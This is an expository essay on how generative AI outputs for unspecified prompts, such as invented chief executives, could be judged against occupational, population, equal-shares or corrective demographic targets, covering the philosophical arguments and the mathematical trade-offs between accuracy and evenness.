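# Demographic accuracy, social desirability and perceived quality as fairness targets for generative AI

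## What a demographic target is and what it is asked to do

Generative AI models produce text or pictures from a written prompt. Many prompts ask for a person but say little about them. For example, "a CEO in the United States" leaves out gender, race and age, so the model has to fill them in. A single output shows little about how the model does this, but many outputs form a distribution, with some share of women, Asian characters and people over sixty. A demographic target is a distribution that someone has adopted as the standard those shares should meet. Some people want such a target to make outputs match a real population, while others want it to keep the model from producing things that society finds objectionable. Anyone who sells the model also needs users to think the outputs are good.

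As part of a larger benchmark in *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted six language models from six developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model, which is at least 23 out of 30. A model that chose gender by tossing a fair coin would produce 23 or more women in about one of every 380 sets of 30, so chance is a poor explanation.

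In the output of the model with the fewest women, 77% of chief executives are women. Whether that is a success depends on the target. Women are 33.0% of current chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of the population, and a rule of equal shares for women and men would set the target at 50%. The model overshoots the first target by 44 percentage points and the other two by 27. Someone who wants to weaken the stereotype that bosses are men might think 77% about right. Zheng and colleagues also leave room for the view that no distribution should serve as a standard here.

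We cannot choose between these readings by looking at the outputs alone. An invented chief executive has no real gender for the model to get wrong, so no single character is an error. Only the set of characters can be judged, and that requires a target from outside the set. Suppose a seventh model generated 30 chief executives, 33% of them women. It would meet one standard and fall 17 points short of the others. Sampling 3,000 characters would give a more precise estimate of the model's output but would not show which standard to use.

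### References and targets

An unspecified prompt asks for a person but leaves gender, race, age or another demographic trait for the model to fill in. The output distribution is each group's share of the outputs when many people send the same prompt, or one person sends it many times. If 23 of 30 characters are women, the share of women is 77%. Zheng and colleagues exclude outputs with no readable gender or race from the shares and report the number of them separately. A reference distribution is each group's measured share of a real population, such as the 33.0% of chief executives who are women. A target is a distribution that someone adopts as the standard for outputs.

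The same number can be both a reference and a target, so the two are easy to confuse. The 33.0% figure is true whether or not anyone thinks a model should reproduce it. It becomes a target only when somebody decides that invented chief executives ought to resemble the people who currently hold the job, and better labour statistics cannot settle that question. A target also doesn't have to come from a reference. People propose 50% as the standard even though no survey has found that half of all chief executives are women.

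### Four kinds of target

An occupational target equals the demographic make-up of the people who now hold the job, so it differs from job to job. Women were 20.3% of software developers and 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, the official series behind the 33.0% figure.

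The target also changes with the definition of the job. The official count of chief executives includes the heads of firms of every size. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators* also includes legislators, and women make up 29.6% of that combined group in 2024. In the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US companies by revenue, 55 chief executives, or 11%, are women (Lake, 2026, *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026*). Fortune (2026) counted 34 women, or 6.8%, among the heads of the 500 largest companies in the world, a group that might suit a prompt that names no country. A claim that a model "matches reality" is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which group they used for comparison.

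A population target is the demographic make-up of everyone living in the place that the prompt names or the evaluator assumes. For the United States, the target is 49.8% women, whether the character is a nurse, an engineer or a cleaner. The figure comes from United Nations estimates of residents by sex, while a fictional character's gender comes from pronouns and similar wording. Zheng and colleagues use sex as a proxy for gender and acknowledge that the two differ.

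An equal-shares target gives every category the same share. With two genders, each gets 50%, which is almost the same as the population target in the CEO example. The two targets differ much more for race. The US census breakdown in the same benchmark has eight categories, so equal shares would give each 12.5%, but non-Hispanic white residents are 57.8% of the population and Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander residents about 0.2%. Equal shares also depend on how finely the evaluator divides people up. If men, women and all other genders count as three categories, women get 33.3%, which is almost exactly the occupational figure, although the reasoning behind it is completely different.

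A corrective target deliberately shows an under-represented group more often than it occurs. One way to build it, which Zheng and colleagues give as an illustration, is to multiply each group's share of the population by a weight and then rescale so that the shares again add up to 100%. With two groups, where p is the real share of women and w is their weight:

target share of women = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

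If the baseline is the resident population and each woman counts twice (p = 0.498, w = 2), the target is 66.5%. A weight of 3.4 raises it to 77%, which would put the model at the bottom of the observed range on target. If the baseline is instead current chief executives (p = 0.33), a weight of 2 gives 49.6%, which nobody could distinguish from the unweighted population target of 49.8% by looking at outputs. Someone who wants to show more women in charge therefore can't set a target without specifying which group gains, by how much, relative to which baseline, and which groups give up the difference.

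Applied to 30 invented chief executives, the targets come out as follows.

| Standard | Share of women | Women among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational, all US chief executives | 33.0% | 10 |
| Occupational, Fortune 500 only | 11% | 3 |
| Population, US residents | 49.8% | 15 |
| Equal shares, two genders | 50% | 15 |
| Equal shares, three genders | 33.3% | 10 |
| Corrective, residents with women counted twice | 66.5% | 20 |
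| What the six models produced | 77–100% | 23–30 |

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, use the terms proportional, uniform and substantive equality instead. In their example, a request for ten pictures of CEOs would return one, five or ten women, respectively. They base the figure of one woman on the Fortune 500. The official count of all chief executives would give three.

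### Why fairness tests for decisions do not supply a target

Computer scientists had worked out many definitions of fairness before generative models became common, but most of them concern decisions about real people. Suppose a company screens 100 men and 50 women for a chief executive's post. A rule of equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, requires the screen to pass the same fraction of each group, so if it passes 20 of the men, it must pass 10 of the women. The shortlist is then one-third women, like the applicant pool. A rule of equal error rates, also known as equalized odds, requires the screen to pass the same fraction of women as of men among applicants who would do the job well, and likewise among those who would do it badly.

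Neither equal selection rates nor equal error rates determines what share of invented chief executives should be women. Equal selection rates require a pool of candidates whose genders are fixed before the selection, and invented characters don't come from such a pool. An evaluator could make one up, for instance by treating every US resident or every current chief executive as a candidate, but then the choice of pool would set the target and the fairness rule would add nothing. Equal error rates also require a fact about how well each applicant would have done, and no such fact exists for a fictional person.

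Zheng and colleagues examine thirteen criteria of this sort and find that none provides a target. Most can't be applied for lack of a real person whose group is known, a true outcome, or both. Others need a measure of how similar two existing people are, or a causal model of how gender affected a decision. Under the remaining criterion, "fairness through unawareness", a system may not use gender as an input. The CEO prompt meets this criterion because it doesn't mention gender, but 77% to 100% of the characters were still women.

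*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a further obstacle for language models in general. It is unclear which population a general-purpose model should be fair to, because the model serves many places and uses at once and its training text is not a register of people. By contrast, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend usually serves one jurisdiction, so its evaluators know whose rates to compare. On the CEO question, the paper reports that search engines face an open choice between equal representation and a distribution weighted toward the CEOs of the user's home location.

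The older criteria are still useful where the data they require exist. If a company uses the same language model to rank real résumés, it has a pool of applicants and eventually a record of who did well, so both criteria apply to the ranking.

### Three aims

Demographic accuracy is how closely the output distribution matches a stated real population. The population has to be stated because a series of characters can match the demographics of the workforce but not those of the residents, as happened with the seventh model.

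Meeting a demographic target is different from getting a fact right. Some prompts don't mention gender or race but still have a factual answer. The only correct answer to a request for the chief executive of General Motors is Mary Barra. A request for a German soldier in 1943 could be met by many individuals, but the historical record greatly limits who they could be, and a model that depicts such soldiers as people of all races and both sexes misrepresents the past. Pictures of this kind from Google's Gemini model caused a public dispute in 2024. Richter and colleagues distinguish historically specific requests, where verifiable facts make some depictions accurate and others inaccurate, from requests like "a picture of a CEO", where statistics exist but it remains unclear whether a model should reproduce them. A user can also set the target in the prompt, for example by asking for 30 chief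 executives "in the proportions of the current US workforce", and the model then has to match those proportions.

Social desirability is the aim of avoiding outputs that are widely judged objectionable. Zheng and colleagues draw on scholarship in which the harms include stereotyping, demeaning portrayal, erasure and "symbolic annihilation", a term that the sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied in 1978 to the treatment of women in the mass media. Demographic shares measure only part of this. A model could write stories with a balanced 15 women and 15 men and still repeat a stereotype by having every woman defer to a male founder.

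Survey researchers use "social desirability" to mean the tendency of respondents to give answers that make them look good. A person who is asked how many pictures of chief executives should show women may say "half" because it sounds fair-minded, whatever they would prefer to see. As a fairness target for generative models, the phrase instead describes the outputs themselves. The survey bias can still affect research on this target, since respondents who are asked which outputs they object to may overstate their objections.

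Perceived quality is how good, fitting or useful users judge an output to be. Users normally see one output or a handful, so they judge the item and not the distribution. Richter and colleagues had people judge distributions by showing them pictures of ten CEOs at a time, with anywhere from zero to ten women, and asking which mix was appropriate. Appropriateness is close to perceived quality, though not quite the same. The 120 US participants who judged CEOs believed on average that 80% of real CEOs are men. The mix they called appropriate had about 14 points fewer men, or roughly 34% women.

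At the extremes, demographic accuracy and social desirability mostly agree. A model that wrote only male chief executives would miss every reference distribution above, even the 6.8% for the world's largest companies, and would leave women out of the role entirely. Raising the share of women from zero to 33% helps on both counts. From 33% to 50%, the two aims can conflict. Each increase moves the outputs further from the workforce distribution, and whether it makes them less objectionable depends on whether people see a two-to-one male majority as repeating a stereotype or as a plain fact. If the reference is US residents instead, the same increases bring the outputs closer to the population, and the two aims no longer conflict in that range.

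Accuracy and perceived quality are harder to reconcile, because users judge pictures against their own beliefs and few know the official labour statistics. Participants thought the true share of women was about 20%, so it seems to be a coincidence that the 34% they found appropriate nearly equals the official 33.0%. A model that matched the Fortune 500, at 11%, would be accurate about large companies but would show these users fewer women than they think there are.

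A plainly demeaning output fails on both social desirability and perceived quality. For example, a story about a chief executive that dwells on her clothes is objectionable, and it doesn't help a user who needs a character for a business case. The two criteria conflict under a corrective target of 77% women. Supporters of the target may value each of those women as a counter to a stereotype, while a user with the average participant's expectations finds the mix wrong. Users also disagree with each other. Of the people who judged CEOs, 12% wanted a male majority even larger than the one they believed to exist, and 16% wanted more women than men.

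## Moral arguments for and against each target

Users disagree about the right mix of characters, so anyone who adopts a target should give a reason to those who disagree. The arguments for accuracy, desirability and quality all depend on assumptions about how people interpret a generated character, and these assumptions often determine which target an argument supports.

### Outputs should not mislead

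The best argument for demographic accuracy runs as follows.

1. People form beliefs about groups partly from the pictures and stories they see.
2. If the demographic shares in those pictures and stories differ from the real ones, people tend to form false beliefs.
3. A developer who can cheaply avoid spreading false beliefs ought to do so.
4. Therefore, a developer ought to make the output distribution match the real population.

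Whether generated images change beliefs is an empirical question. Even if they do, a picture of an invented character cannot be false, because it contains no claim. For example, a picture of a woman at a boardroom table contains no statement about how many chief executives are women.

People can mislead each other without stating anything false. An estate agent who photographs only the one sunny room in a dark flat tells no lie but misleads buyers, who expect the photographs to be representative. Generated characters can mislead in the same way if people expect them to be representative. People might take a generated picture as a sample, a typical example or a claim.

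Suppose a teacher asks for 30 chief executives for a slideshow about who runs American companies. The pupils will probably treat the slides as a rough sample, and if 23 of the 30 are women, they will greatly overestimate women's share of the job. The accuracy argument is strong here and supports the occupational target of 33.0%, or 10 women. It is weaker for a novelist who asks for a single character, because one example gives almost no information about proportions, and a woman in the role is not misleading when a third of real chief executives are women. If the novelist asks hundreds of times over several years, though, the pattern could start to matter.

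Accuracy can also mean showing a typical example. A children's dictionary may print a robin next to the word "bird", and readers don't conclude that most birds are robins. Someone who wants a typical chief executive in this sense wants the most common kind each time. If two-thirds of chief executives are men, every picture would show a man. Each picture would be a fair example, but the set would include no women, while someone who wants the set to match the population would want one-third women. Some users seem to prefer typical examples. In the experiment by Richter and colleagues, 14% of all answers across six roles favoured a picture with only the more common gender, although these participants believed that the other gender was also present in the role.

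Sometimes an output is used to make a factual claim. If a newspaper prints a generated picture above the words "the central bank's new board", the picture is wrong unless the real board looks like that, and this judgment doesn't depend on any demographic target. This is difficult for developers because users can add such a caption after the model has already filled in the traits the prompt left unspecified.

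The argument is therefore strongest for sets of outputs that people read as samples. Zheng and colleagues similarly accept workforce shares as a standard for openly simulating a workforce, but they object to using them by default because of how those shares arise. An occupation's make-up reflects schooling, barriers to entry, promotion practices and discrimination, and the final figure does not show how much each contributed. If bias kept some women out of top jobs, a model that reproduces the 33.0% repeats the effects of that bias in fiction, where no labour market limits who can hold the post.

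This objection is strong against anyone who calls the occupational target fair, as though the current workforce showed who deserves to appear in the role. It is weaker against someone who only wants to inform people. A map of air pollution is still useful even if some of the factories causing it broke the law, and a pupil who learns that two-thirds of chief executives are men has learned something about inequality.

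Zheng and colleagues defend the population target partly on the ground that treating an identity found among a country's residents as incompatible with a role needs justification. That is a good reason to include women among the chief executives, but it doesn't justify a share of 49.8%, because a model that wrote 33% women would include them too. To justify 49.8%, they add a presumption that every resident should count equally, and they accept that without this premise or another allocation rule their method yields no target.

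### Reflecting or correcting the job market

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, faced the same choice when studying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 396,000 completions of openings such as "The woman works as a" and recorded the jobs. These openings reverse the chief executive prompt by giving the gender and leaving the model to supply the job. To compare the results with US labour statistics, they rescaled the completions by each group's real share of the workforce and calculated the fraction of women each job would have.

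Of the 50 most frequent jobs, 44 could be matched to official categories, and for most of these the model's share of women was close to the real one. Where the two differed, the model's share was usually closer to an equal split. It was on average 8.7 percentage points above the real share in jobs where women are less than a quarter of the workforce, and 6.5 points below it in jobs where they are more than three-quarters.

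The model also gave women a narrower set of jobs than men. Eight jobs accounted for half of the completions for women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common jobs for women made up 41% of their completions, whereas the top five in the real workforce employ 17% of women. The model made 18% of Hispanic women waitresses, when the true figure is 3%. So a model can come close to the real share of women within each job and still repeat a stereotype about women's work by writing far too many waitresses and nurses, which an evaluator who checked only the gender balance of each job would miss.

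Kirk and colleagues conclude that language models should not make occupational segregation look worse than it is, but they leave open whether models should reflect the real distribution or correct it. The extra 8.7 points are an error if the target is the real distribution within each occupation, and an improvement if the target is equal shares.

### Outputs should not harm the groups they depict

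The case for social desirability rests on representational harm, damage to a group's standing or self-image caused by how others depict it. Allocative harm, by contrast, is the loss of a job, a loan or some other resource. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives examples of representational harm. Pictures of female nurses and male doctors stereotype both sexes, output that compares a group of people to animals demeans that group, and an image generator that never depicts transgender or non-binary people erases them.

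A single demeaning picture is objectionable by itself, whereas a single male doctor is not. Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Discrimination*, a legal analysis focused on the European Union, therefore separate demeaning and abusive content from "inadequate representation", which an observer can detect only by counting across many outputs. The argument about demographic shares concerns this second kind of harm:

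1. Members of a group suffer harm when the depictions around them confine the group to a few roles or leave it out.
2. A set of outputs can do this even if no single output is objectionable.
3. A developer who can prevent the harm at little cost to others ought to do so.
4. Therefore, a developer ought to adjust the output distribution when it confines or omits a group.

There is good evidence that a model's outputs can form stereotyped patterns. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) found in *Laissez-Faire Harms* that a Claude model used the name "Juan" for a struggling student 1,380 times and for a star student once. Any one story about a struggling student called Juan could still be sensitive and well written.

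In some cases an advocate of accuracy would make the same complaint. Hacker and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* investigation of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. When reporters asked for a person receiving social services, the model produced only non-white people, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. That result fails both aims. The harm argument adds a separate objection only when the stereotype matches the statistics, as it does for male chief executives.

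#### Does absence harm anyone?

The people a model leaves out usually lose nothing that a court can easily measure. Under EU law, a person claiming discrimination normally has to show a "particular disadvantage", such as a refused loan. Hacker and colleagues think the link between pictures of white male chief executives and such a disadvantage will often be too tenuous to prove.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the law should also recognise intangible harms, citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court decision against racial segregation in public schools. The court held that separate schools were unequal even if their buildings, curricula and teachers' salaries matched, because separation gave Black children a "feeling of inferiority". They stress that they are not equating biased pictures with segregation. The case shows that the law can recognise harm without material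 loss, but it doesn't show that generated pictures cause such harm or how serious it would be. The comparison is also limited because a user who dislikes a picture can ask for another, whereas the state forced those children into separate schools.

Two German rulings help show when leaving a group out might count as discrimination. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court decided that a bank did not discriminate against a woman by using the grammatically masculine word for "customer" in its forms, because people commonly understand the word to cover both sexes. In 2021 a Frankfurt court ruled against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because its online shop offered only "Mr" and "Ms", which forced non-binary customers to deny their identity. A model that seldom shows a group unprompted is more like the bank's form, while a model that cannot depict the group even on request is closer to the railway's.

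Even if absence harms people, we still wouldn't know what share would end the harm. Under a population target, a user who generated 30 characters would have roughly a 6% chance of seeing at least one Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, since the group is about 0.2% of US residents. Equal shares across the eight census categories would produce about four, but the group would then appear at about sixty times its share of the population. Hacker and colleagues accept that nobody can give every ethnicity, gender, disability and age group equal representation in every context. They ask for more diversity than the models of 2024 offered, but don't specify how much.

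A developer's choice of measure can imply a numerical target even if the developer never set one. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) proposes measuring diversity by entropy, which is highest when all groups have the same share. A developer who maximised entropy would in effect adopt an equal-shares target, although a model can stop erasing a group long before it reaches equal shares.

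#### Whose disapproval counts?

Social desirability relies on wide disapproval as its test, which is a poor guide to harm. In a country where most people disapprove of same-sex couples, a model that avoided whatever the majority objected to would leave those couples out, which is the kind of erasure the target should prevent. Most people may also not notice when a small group is missing. It makes more sense to treat disapproval as evidence of harm rather than the test for it, and to give more weight to disapproval from the people who would suffer the harm.

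Hacker and colleagues expect that the right depiction of heart surgeons may differ between the United States, India and Mozambique. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) accepts that some biases are legitimate cultural specificity or creative variation, and notes that generative models at least make such choices visible enough for users to contest. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) suggests that they are hard to contest in court, because discrimination law compares a practice with a neutral baseline and generative AI has no obvious one. Its statistical default is the culture of the majority, so a developer who keeps that default favors the majority.

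#### Does an idealised picture hide inequality?

Hacker and colleagues say they would rather have the technology represent a more equitable society than replicate existing biases. Critics can reply that such images make society look fairer than it is. If 77% of generated chief executives are women, a viewer may conclude that women no longer face barriers to the top job and lose interest in removing them.

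Supporters of a corrective target have an answer to this objection, but it depends on separating the true belief that most chief executives are men from the stereotype that men are better suited to the job. An ideal corrective picture would weaken the stereotype without changing the belief about numbers, but it is unclear whether pictures can do this. Viewers may revise both beliefs if they take the pictures as a sample of real chief executives, or neither if they dismiss them as fiction. The objection is weaker where the true figures are easy to find, and stronger for a child who learns about jobs mainly from generated stories.

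### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

The conflict between accuracy and harm is part of an older philosophical dispute about base rates. A base rate is how common something is in a population, before considering evidence about a particular case. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, gives the example of a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time and reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Of every 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese fighters for Cambodian ones, so the chance that the reported fighter is Cambodian is 12 in 29, or 41%. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate.

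Gendler then describes a 1995 dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington. Franklin had been the club's first Black member, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black. A woman handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. She clearly did something wrong, even though her assumption was consistent with the base rate.

Gendler uses cases like this to argue that people who live in a racially unequal society and reject its stereotypes face a dilemma. They must either fail to take in accurate information about group differences, which is irrational, or take it in and bear the mental burden of associations that come to mind whether or not they endorse them. Gendler cites experiments in which white students performed worse on a test of self-control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one, and others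 in which a reminder of a negative stereotype lowered people's test scores. She concludes that such a society seems "to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". Large replications since then have often found little or no effect for stereotype threat and for the depletion of self-control, which weakens her account of the mental burden, but the puzzle about Franklin doesn't depend on those experiments.

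Several philosophers deny that the dilemma is unavoidable. Madva argues in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* that the trouble lies in how readily our knowledge of stereotypes comes to mind, rather than in having it. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* makes a practical version of this reply, arguing that people can change their surroundings to avoid activating the biasing associations. Puddifoot (2017) argues in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias* that automatic stereotyping is often bad for knowledge as well as for ethics, even when the stereotype reflects a real pattern.

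The Cosmos Club case fits Puddifoot's point because the woman used an accurate statistic but overlooked better evidence. If the club had 40 Black attendants and two Black members, a Black man in the lobby was 95% likely to be an attendant, going by race alone. But Franklin recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Even if one attendant in 50 was out of uniform at any time, the probability that he was an attendant falls to about 29%.

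Other philosophers think it can be wrong to apply a generalisation about a group to one of its members, even after weighing all the evidence properly. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), considers a "rational racist" who infers from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly, in a society where the statistics support the inference. Basu argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, so belief is subject to moral as well as evidential norms. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If most Salvadoran employees at a school are janitors, a particular Salvadoran employee may well be one. For Bolinger, that probability isn't enough to take it for granted, because a mistake is harmful and relying on such generalisations makes the same group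 bear the mistakes repeatedly.

Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), objects to letting moral stakes change how much evidence a belief needs. On Gardiner's view, evidence alone justifies a belief such as "she is probably an administrative assistant", and any moral fault lies in the person's wider understanding, such as how they explain the pattern. This seems right for beliefs about what is probable, but it is harder to apply to the woman at the club, who treated her assumption as certain and gave an order.

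All these cases involve a belief about a real person. A generated chief executive, unlike Franklin, does not exist, so a mistaken guess insults nobody, and the arguments of Basu and Bolinger do not directly condemn a model that makes 67% of its chief executives men. They apply later, if someone who has seen many such pictures mistakes the woman at the head of a meeting table for an assistant. The reply about local surroundings applies more directly, because generated pictures are part of people's surroundings. If frequent pictures of male bosses make the association come to mind more easily, a developer could show fewer of them while the true figure remains available to anyone who looks it up. That would be a reason to adopt a corrective target without denying the statistics.

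### Forbidden base rates

People sometimes refuse on moral grounds to use a statistic they would accept in another setting. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call these statistics "forbidden base rates". They asked participants to set insurance premiums for neighbourhoods with different levels of risk. In some versions, participants also learned that risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler reports that most participants accepted higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods when race wasn't mentioned, but rejected them once they knew of the link. Self-described liberals objected especially strongly. Racial egalitarians were the least likely to use the race-linked figures and the angriest at people who did.

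The risk figures were equally good in both versions, so the participants were not responding to the quality of the evidence. Gendler counts this as an epistemic cost because they set aside relevant information. But she also describes a more defensible way to reach the same decision. An insurer could take the figures into account, recognise that they reflect racial inequality, and decide on moral grounds to spread the cost more evenly.

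Similarly, a developer who knows that women are 33.0% of chief executives and adopts a 50% target has not ignored a base rate, but one who hides or disputes the 33.0% to protect the target has. The insurance results also suggest that a target can provoke anger because it is accurate, at least where race is involved. They don't show that people will object to every accurate share, and Richter and colleagues' participants generally wanted pictures to match the gender balance they believed to be real. The insurance case concerns race rather than gender, and it also differs because a premium takes money from residents, whereas a picture of a chief executive does not.

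### Users should get what they asked for

The argument for perceived quality is that a prompt serves the user's own purposes. A client who commissions a drawing expects the illustrator to fill in missing details as the client would want, not to use the commission to improve the client's opinions. If a model takes the illustrator's place, it should fill in gender and race as the user would find most fitting. Richter and colleagues add that a system that consistently departs from what users find appropriate may nudge them away from their own standards without their noticing.

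This argument is most persuasive when the user has stated a wish. A person who asks for a female chief executive and receives a man has a clear complaint under any of the targets. If the prompt doesn't specify a gender, neither a man nor a woman is closer to what the user asked for. The developer then has to guess, based on what most users would prefer or what this user has preferred before.

The fact that users prefer a result does not show that it is right. They may prefer a demographic mix because they are mistaken about the facts, like the participants who estimated that women make up about 20% of chief executives. They may also want something that harms other people. For example, an employer may like recruitment posters with only white faces, and a measure of user satisfaction would not count the applicants whom the posters discourage. And if people learn what a chief executive looks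 like partly from generated pictures, matching a model to their preferences could mean matching it to its own earlier output.

Richter and colleagues say that their results do not determine what is ethically appropriate. They suggest that participants might change their answers after reflecting on the principles behind different mixes, and they accept that designers may put ideals ahead of users' preferences if they disclose this. Disclosure partly answers the complaint about influence, because a user who knows that a model is designed to favour balance can ask for something else.

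Hacker and colleagues propose letting the businesses that deploy a model choose how inclusive its outputs should be, above a minimum guaranteed by law. This would respect a wider range of purposes than a single target for everyone, but a default target would still be needed for unspecified prompts from people who never open the settings.

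## What mathematics shows about the conflict

When a prompt doesn't specify gender, an image model will produce some share of women, whether or not anyone chose that share. If two targets call for different shares, the model cannot match both exactly. Even a model that meets a target exactly can still look biased to someone who sees only a few pictures, because the share in a small sample often differs from the overall share.

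### Distances between targets

If x% of the chief executives a model generates are women, the model misses the occupational target of 33% by the difference between x and 33, and the equal-shares target of 50% by the difference between x and 50. Between 33% and 50%, the two misses add up to 17 percentage points, because each point closer to one target is a point further from the other. Outside that range the total is larger. A model at 41.5% misses both targets by 8.5 points, and any other share would miss at least one of them by more.

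Better training data or a better algorithm cannot bring the total below 17, but if the total is well above 17, the model could move closer to both targets at once. The lowest share of women that Zheng and colleagues observed, 77%, misses the two targets by a total of 71 points. Lowering it to 50% would reduce both misses, so people who disagree about these two targets could still agree on that change. Supporters of a corrective target, however, would have a reason to object.

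The size of the conflict depends on the job. For software developers, who are mostly men, and for elementary and middle school teachers, who are mostly women, the occupational and equal-shares targets are about 30 percentage points apart. The two targets are the same for a job that women and men hold equally.

With more than two groups, we can measure how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their group shares. It equals the smallest fraction of outputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For two genders, it is the gap in the share of women. For the eight US census categories, the non-Hispanic white share is 57.8% under the population target and 12.5% under the equal-shares target. The two targets are therefore at least 45 points apart, so no model can be within 22 points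 of both.

That conflict is much larger than the 17 points for chief executives' gender, but it shrinks with fewer categories. If the evaluator uses only two categories, non-Hispanic white residents and everyone else, the distance to equal shares falls to about 8 points.

Total distance doesn't determine a best compromise, because every share from 33% to 50% misses the two targets by a combined 17 percentage points. An evaluator who squares each miss before adding them will favour 41.5%, because squaring makes one large miss worse than two medium ones. Squaring may be a sensible way to treat two groups who disagree, but choosing it is a judgment about fairness between them.

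### Why accurate sampling can look biased

So far x has been a long-run share, but users see small sets of pictures. Suppose 10% of people in a role are women, close to the 11% among Fortune 500 chief executives. An image generator matches this share if each picture independently has a 10% chance of showing a woman. The probability that a set of four pictures contains no women is then 0.9⁴, or 66%, so most users would see only men even though the model is perfectly accurate.

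If a model shows women in 33% of its images of chief executives, the chance that a set of four is all male is 0.67 to the fourth power, or 20%. If a million people each asked for four chief executives, about 200,000 would get four men, and some would post the result as proof of bias. A single all-male set is weak evidence, because a model at 33% is only about three times as likely to produce one as a model at 50%. An evaluator needs roughly 50 outputs to tell those two models apart with 80% reliability.

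A developer might respond by discarding every all-male set and generating a new one. This changes the long-run share, as the last column shows.

| Women in the long run | Chance of no women in 4 pictures | Chance of no women in 10 pictures | Share of women if all-male sets of 4 are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 29% |
| 33% | 20% | 2% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 53% |

With a target of 33% women, the developer can avoid the distortion by planning each set of four pictures as a whole. If 68% of the sets contain one woman and 32% contain two, the average is 1.32 women per set, which is exactly 33%, and no user sees an all-male set. Few users would mind that the pictures in a set are no longer independent.

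Planning each set doesn't resolve the conflict for a role that is 10% women. A set of four with at least one woman is at least 25% women, so a rule against all-male sets makes the long-run share of women at least two and a half times the real one. The developer has to give up either the rule or demographic accuracy. Larger sets ease the problem, since one woman in ten pictures is exactly 10%. With a single picture, every output is all one gender, so no rule about sets can help.

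### A limit on being both correct and even

In *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) derived a different limit on questions with a correct answer. They first circulated the paper in February 2025 as *Fact-or-Fair*, which is still the name of their benchmark.

They measure how evenly a model spreads its answers across groups with normalised entropy. If there are k groups and group i gets a share pᵢ of the answers, then

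evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

A model that always names the same group scores 0, and one that names every group equally often scores 1.

1. Take a question with k possible answers, one of them correct, and let the model give the correct answer a fraction a of the time.
2. The other k − 1 groups share the remaining 1 − a.
3. Entropy is highest when they share it equally, so that each gets (1 − a)/(k − 1).
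4. Therefore, the evenness can be at most

[−a ln a − (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln k

With two groups and 90% accuracy, the numerator is 0.325 and the denominator is ln 2, or 0.693, so the maximum evenness is about 0.47. With four groups and 75% accuracy, the maximum is 0.837 divided by 1.386, or about 0.60. Evenness is 0 for a model that is always right and can reach 1 for a model that guesses at random.

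#### What the limit covers

Accuracy here means naming the correct group, for example when someone asks whether men or women have the higher unemployment rate. Demographic accuracy differs because a model that matches the workforce has to show both genders. If 33% of the chief executives it shows are women, its evenness, measured by entropy, is 0.91. That looks close to ideal, although the share of women is 17 points below half. At the Fortune 500's 11%, evenness falls to 0.50. Entropy changes slowly near an equal split and quickly near the extremes, so an evaluator who relies on it will see almost no conflict for chief executives in general and a serious one for those at the largest companies.

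The limit also applies only when someone scores the same answers for both correctness and evenness. Huang and colleagues want accuracy on factual questions and evenness on questions about individuals, such as a request to guess the gender of one unemployed person, so the limit doesn't prevent a model from scoring 100% on each. The difficulty is deciding which kind of question a prompt is, and the title of the published version, from November 2025, refers to this boundary. The prompt "a CEO in the United States" has no correct answer, so the limit applies to it only if an evaluator first decides that one gender counts as correct.

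#### What the scores showed

The benchmark uses 19 statistics about the United States, including unemployment, crime and life expectancy. The researchers tested six language models and four image generators, all since overtaken by newer models. They asked the language models each factual question three times and each question about individuals 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest overall score, and the table gives its results. The right-hand column comes from the plain versions of the questions.

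| GPT-4o | Factual questions | Questions about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: accuracy | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Gender: evenness | 3.1% | 97.1% |
| Race: accuracy | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| Race: evenness | 3.5% | 94.3% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and 25% for race. So GPT-4o mostly gave the true answer when asked for a gender fact and answered almost at random when asked about a person, as the benchmark requires. When the researchers added statistical evidence about groups to the gender questions about individuals, accuracy rose to 63.9% and evenness fell to 83.9%. This trade-off arises because the same answers count towards both scores.

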